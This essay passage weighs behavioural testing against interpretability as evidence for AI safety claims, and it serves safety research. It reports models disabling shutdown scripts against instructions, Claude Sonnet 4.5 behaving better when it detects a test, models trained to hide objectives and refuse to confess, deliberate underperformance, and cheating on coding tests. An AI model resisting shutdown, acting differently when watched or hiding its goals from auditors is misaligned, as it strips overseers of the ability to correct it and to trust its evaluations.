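The first premise is hard to deny for a system that accepts any text or picture. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that testing every possible input is often infeasible because there are too many. The gearbox with the untouched switch illustrates the third premise.

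The fourth premise is true, but nobody relies on test results alone. If testers draw cases at random from the conditions of use, statistics can supply the missing support. Suppose a system passes 3,000 such tests. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably lower. Rarer failures take many more tests to rule out. For a rate of 1 in a million, the same confidence requires about three million tests without a failure, and a model that answers a hundred million requests a day could still fail a hundred times a day at that rate.

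Behavioural testing fails if the system recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, this happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, largely because it had become better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Drawing more cases from the same tests would not have revealed the problem.

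The final step goes too far, because other knowledge can also support a claim about new conditions. Someone who knows that the program trained only in mazes with cheese in the corner has a reason to doubt the program before looking inside it. The Sonnet result required very little knowledge of the model's workings, because the researchers could change something inside the model and measure its behaviour without needing to know how it recognised tests.

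Two further replies defend tests of behaviour. The first is that people define many risks by their effects. A model that deletes a hospital's records does the same damage whether deletion was its goal or it misread an instruction, so testers who count deletions are measuring the right thing. This makes it less important to settle whether a system has a goal, but it doesn't show how the system will behave in a hospital nobody has simulated.

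The other reply is that testers can widen the tests. They can move the cheese, imitate real workplaces, or have one model search for inputs that make another fail. Widening helps most when testers can guess which conditions matter. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that simulations are useful only if they resemble real use, and that real use keeps changing, so today's simulation may not cover what people do with a system next year.

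### The case for looking inside

Kästner and Crook argue that knowing how a system works can show testers where to look. Their example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A map of the important pixels would show that the label mattered but not why. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to a picture of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and similar ones easy to predict. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

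Ordinary testing didn't predict the mistake, but anyone who thought of the trick could have found it with an apple and a sticker. The example suggests only that knowing about the units makes people more likely to think of the trick.

Researchers explained how an image network called InceptionV1 detects curves. The part of the network that does this has more than 50,000 parameters, but they could describe its method in a few sentences. Early units detect short line segments, and later ones combine these into longer lines and then curves. To check this description, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same method, and the new network responded to images in much the same way as the original. This is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because a wrong description would probably have produced a network that didn't detect curves.

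Kästner and Crook answer six objections, including these:

- **Networks are too large.** Researchers don't have to study every weight, because patterns recur. The curve detectors, for example, include many copies of one design at different angles.
- **Companies build models faster than anyone can study them.** Findings may carry over from one model to the next. If they don't, a requirement to understand a system before using it where the stakes are high would at least give governments time to react.

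They don't want to replace tests and simpler explanations. Studying a network's workings takes a lot of time and money, and they think it may be worth doing only where mistakes would have very serious consequences.

Dario Amodei argues more broadly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers can't rule out harmful behaviour while they don't understand the mechanisms that would produce it. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI models and has invested heavily in this research. He says developers also can't rule out "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, because they can currently find them only by trying prompts. He hopes for a tool like an MRI scan that would detect most problems in a model, and says Anthropic aims to have one by 2027.

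Amodei thinks behaviour is especially poor evidence about deceit. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive with asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. The comparison is a stronger objection to interviews than to tests in general, since police also catch terrorists by watching what they do.

### How much of a model have researchers explained?

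Even if knowledge of the workings would be the best support for a safety claim, researchers may not have enough of it. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and other safety researchers debated this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. One way to score an explanation of a part is to replace the part with a simple program that does only what the explanation describes. The score is

(loss without the part − loss with the program) / (loss without the part − loss with the part),

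where "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text, and "without the part" means that its output is fixed at its average. If the loss is 3.00 with the part, 3.10 without it and 3.08 with the program, the explanation recovers 20% of what the part contributes.

The participants estimated that a program that strictly copies repeated sequences would recover only about 10 to 20% of what induction heads contribute. One of the best results they knew of was for an attention head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating earlier words when it shouldn't. A broad explanation of this head recovered 77%, but a more specific one recovered 30 to 40%.

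One participant thought that a safety claim might require an explanation that recovers 99% of a model's performance. GPT-2 Small, a weak model from 2019, achieves most of GPT-4's performance by this kind of measure, because much of predicting text is basic grammar. By a rough estimate from the debate, a 2% loss in performance would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% could therefore leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and more dangerous, than earlier models.

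Another participant replied that the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are probably concentrated in a few places, so an explanation of those places could be valuable even with a low overall score. Some of the missing performance may also come from how the rest of the network reacts to the replacement, not from a mistake in the explanation. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that a high score alone wouldn't show that researchers had explained the dangerous parts.

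These figures are old for this field, and later methods trace much larger models. But Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which suggests that the gap was still wide.

Other sceptics doubt that a system's internal workings are the right place to look. In 2015, users found that a Google image classifier had labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. A parable based on this case imagines two researchers who try to fix the classifier. Alice studies the network, finds units that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. But when the network is edited as her account suggests, it labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people. He suggests adding more and training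 again, which mostly solves the problem.

The parable is invented, so it can't show how often Bob's approach beats Alice's. And his explanation concerns the origin of the behaviour, so it isn't an explanation by effects. Bob could also look for a particular gap in the data because users had already reported the failure, whereas someone making a safety claim has to worry about failures that nobody has seen.

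A related objection is that developers should build systems that people can understand, much as Rudin recommends. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) argues that if networks are simple enough inside for people to take apart, building such systems deliberately may be easier. A commenter on the essay compared a trained network to tangled code that an amateur kept adjusting until it passed every test. Software engineers who need guarantees usually write new code instead of trying to prove such code safe.

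Greenblatt replied to Krueger that partial understanding can be enough, because researchers can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was." Krueger thought that detecting a lie probably would require such detailed knowledge. Direct comparisons of auditing methods offer some evidence about how useful partial knowledge is.

### Auditing models with planted secrets

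In 2025 researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, with different access to the model, to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei describes an exercise of this kind in which some teams used interpretability tools productively. Four teams are too few to separate the value of their tools from the skill of their members, and human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

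Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model it was investigating and sometimes had an extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

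| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's behaviour. Much of their advantage came from the helper, which tried many varied prompts. Without the helper, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

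The effect of tools that use a model's internals depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In models that learned it from example conversations, the tools made hardly any difference. With stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

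Internal tools were very helpful in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the behavioural tools did slightly better, with 15 each. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the internal tools helped there, but when the auditor made the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

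Part of the problem was how the auditor used the tools. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps to narrow as auditors improve, so these results may underestimate what a better auditor could do with the same tools.

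*Pando* (2026) suggests when behaviour is enough. It compares methods on models that explain their own decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every method that used internals. When they were missing or misleading, some internal methods helped, notably ones that use gradients to estimate what mattered for a decision. Like integrated gradients, these methods use internals but often still produce an explanation by effects.

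*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models with planted biases. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often an auditor found it from behaviour alone, with a correlation of 0.79. Behavioural audits may therefore look good partly because the tested models tend to reveal what auditors are looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models that confessed more readily were easier to audit. They mention an earlier exercise in which behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

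An audit that finds a planted secret is also different from one that supports a claim of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

For the hardest group of models, where the tools' average success rate was 22.2%, a clean result lowers the probability that something is there only to about 8%. Each auditor in the experiment also made ten guesses, so false alarms would be common in practice. A clean result from any current tool, behavioural or internal, is therefore fairly weak evidence that nothing is there.

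### The pragmatic turn

Mixed results like these had already led Nanda's team to announce in late 2025 that it would no longer aim to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* recommends choosing a safety problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and using whatever method works, starting with the simplest. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also cites the Sonnet case, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

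The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 making their reconstructions more accurate, without knowing how much accuracy a useful one needed. When it tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody knew to look for.

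Its main example of a simple method concerns shutdown. In an experiment designed by Palisade Research, a model solves a series of maths problems on a computer. The model learns that the computer will shut down before it has finished the problems, and it has access to the shutdown script. Some models disable the script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looks like an attempt at self-preservation.

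Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it treated finishing the problems as its main task and was confused about which instruction took priority. They then changed the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. They did not study the model's activations.

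This is an explanation by effects, backed by an intervention on the input. It supports the claim that in this setting the model resists because the instructions conflict, since a model determined to survive would presumably have resisted under the clearer prompt too. It doesn't show how Gemini weighs one instruction against another, or what it would do if the prompt didn't state the priority. A system that disables its off switch to finish a task is also dangerous, even if it does so out of confusion and doesn't care about surviving.

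The explanation may not extend to other models. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's earlier report, describes a prompt telling models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording made resistance less common but did not always end it in OpenAI's models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models differed greatly, and the wording and position of the instruction mattered. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This would be odd if confusion about priorities were the whole explanation, because developers generally intend the system prompt to take precedence.

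Defenders of full reverse engineering think cases like this show why it is worth pursuing. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on when different hypotheses predict similar behaviour. It points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. In the shutdown case, varying the prompt was enough to distinguish the two hypotheses because they predicted different responses. But a model that cared about survival and had learned to comply whenever an instruction was emphatic would have passed the same test.

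Critics of the pragmatic approach also worry about how it will shape research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a field that judges every method by easy behavioural tests will keep the methods that do best on them, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post noted that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should pursue open-ended work, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team also points out that a measurable task can test understanding, such as predicting the result of an experiment nobody has run.

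Full understanding may also be out of reach, because networks absorb more detail from the world than any person could keep in mind. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that the problems with studying internals don't seem easier to solve than the problems with behavioural tests. It recommends using both in a portfolio of safeguards. This is most useful if the methods fail for different reasons. Two tests that each miss 40% of dangerous models would together miss 16% if their failures were independent, but still 40% if they always missed the same models.

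### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

People evaluate a judge's ruling by the reasons she gives, without examining her brain. In 2019 John Zerilli and co-authors argued that demanding more from machines is a double standard, because human brains are also opaque and people's accounts of their own decisions are often incomplete or wrong. In their view, if explanations in terms of beliefs and goals, at the level of Dennett's intentional stance, are good enough for people, they should be good enough for AI systems.

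This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a complete account of how a network works before using it for anything. But people don't rely on reasons alone when a lot is at stake. Courts publish rulings and allow appeals, banks employ auditors, and airlines use simulators to test whether pilots can land in fog, instead of just asking them.

These checks work partly because of what we already know about people. We think a pilot who lands safely in a simulator will probably land safely at an airport because we have seen many pilots do both. She also has the same kind of brain as other pilots, and we know roughly how fatigue or drink would affect her. We have much less experience of this kind with AI systems, and some of it is discouraging. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 in an addition when it had not done so, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it noticed it was being tested.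 Unlike a pilot's mistake, which affects one aeroplane, a flaw in a model affects everyone who uses a copy of it.

We can therefore justify a different standard for machines without assuming that human reasons are more honest. The standard should depend on how much else we know about the person or system giving the reasons. If an AI system had a long record in real use, and its behaviour in tests predicted its behaviour elsewhere well, we could reasonably ask for less evidence about its workings. We would need to gather that evidence of reliability again for a new model with a different design, much as a pilot has to qualify for each new type of aircraft.
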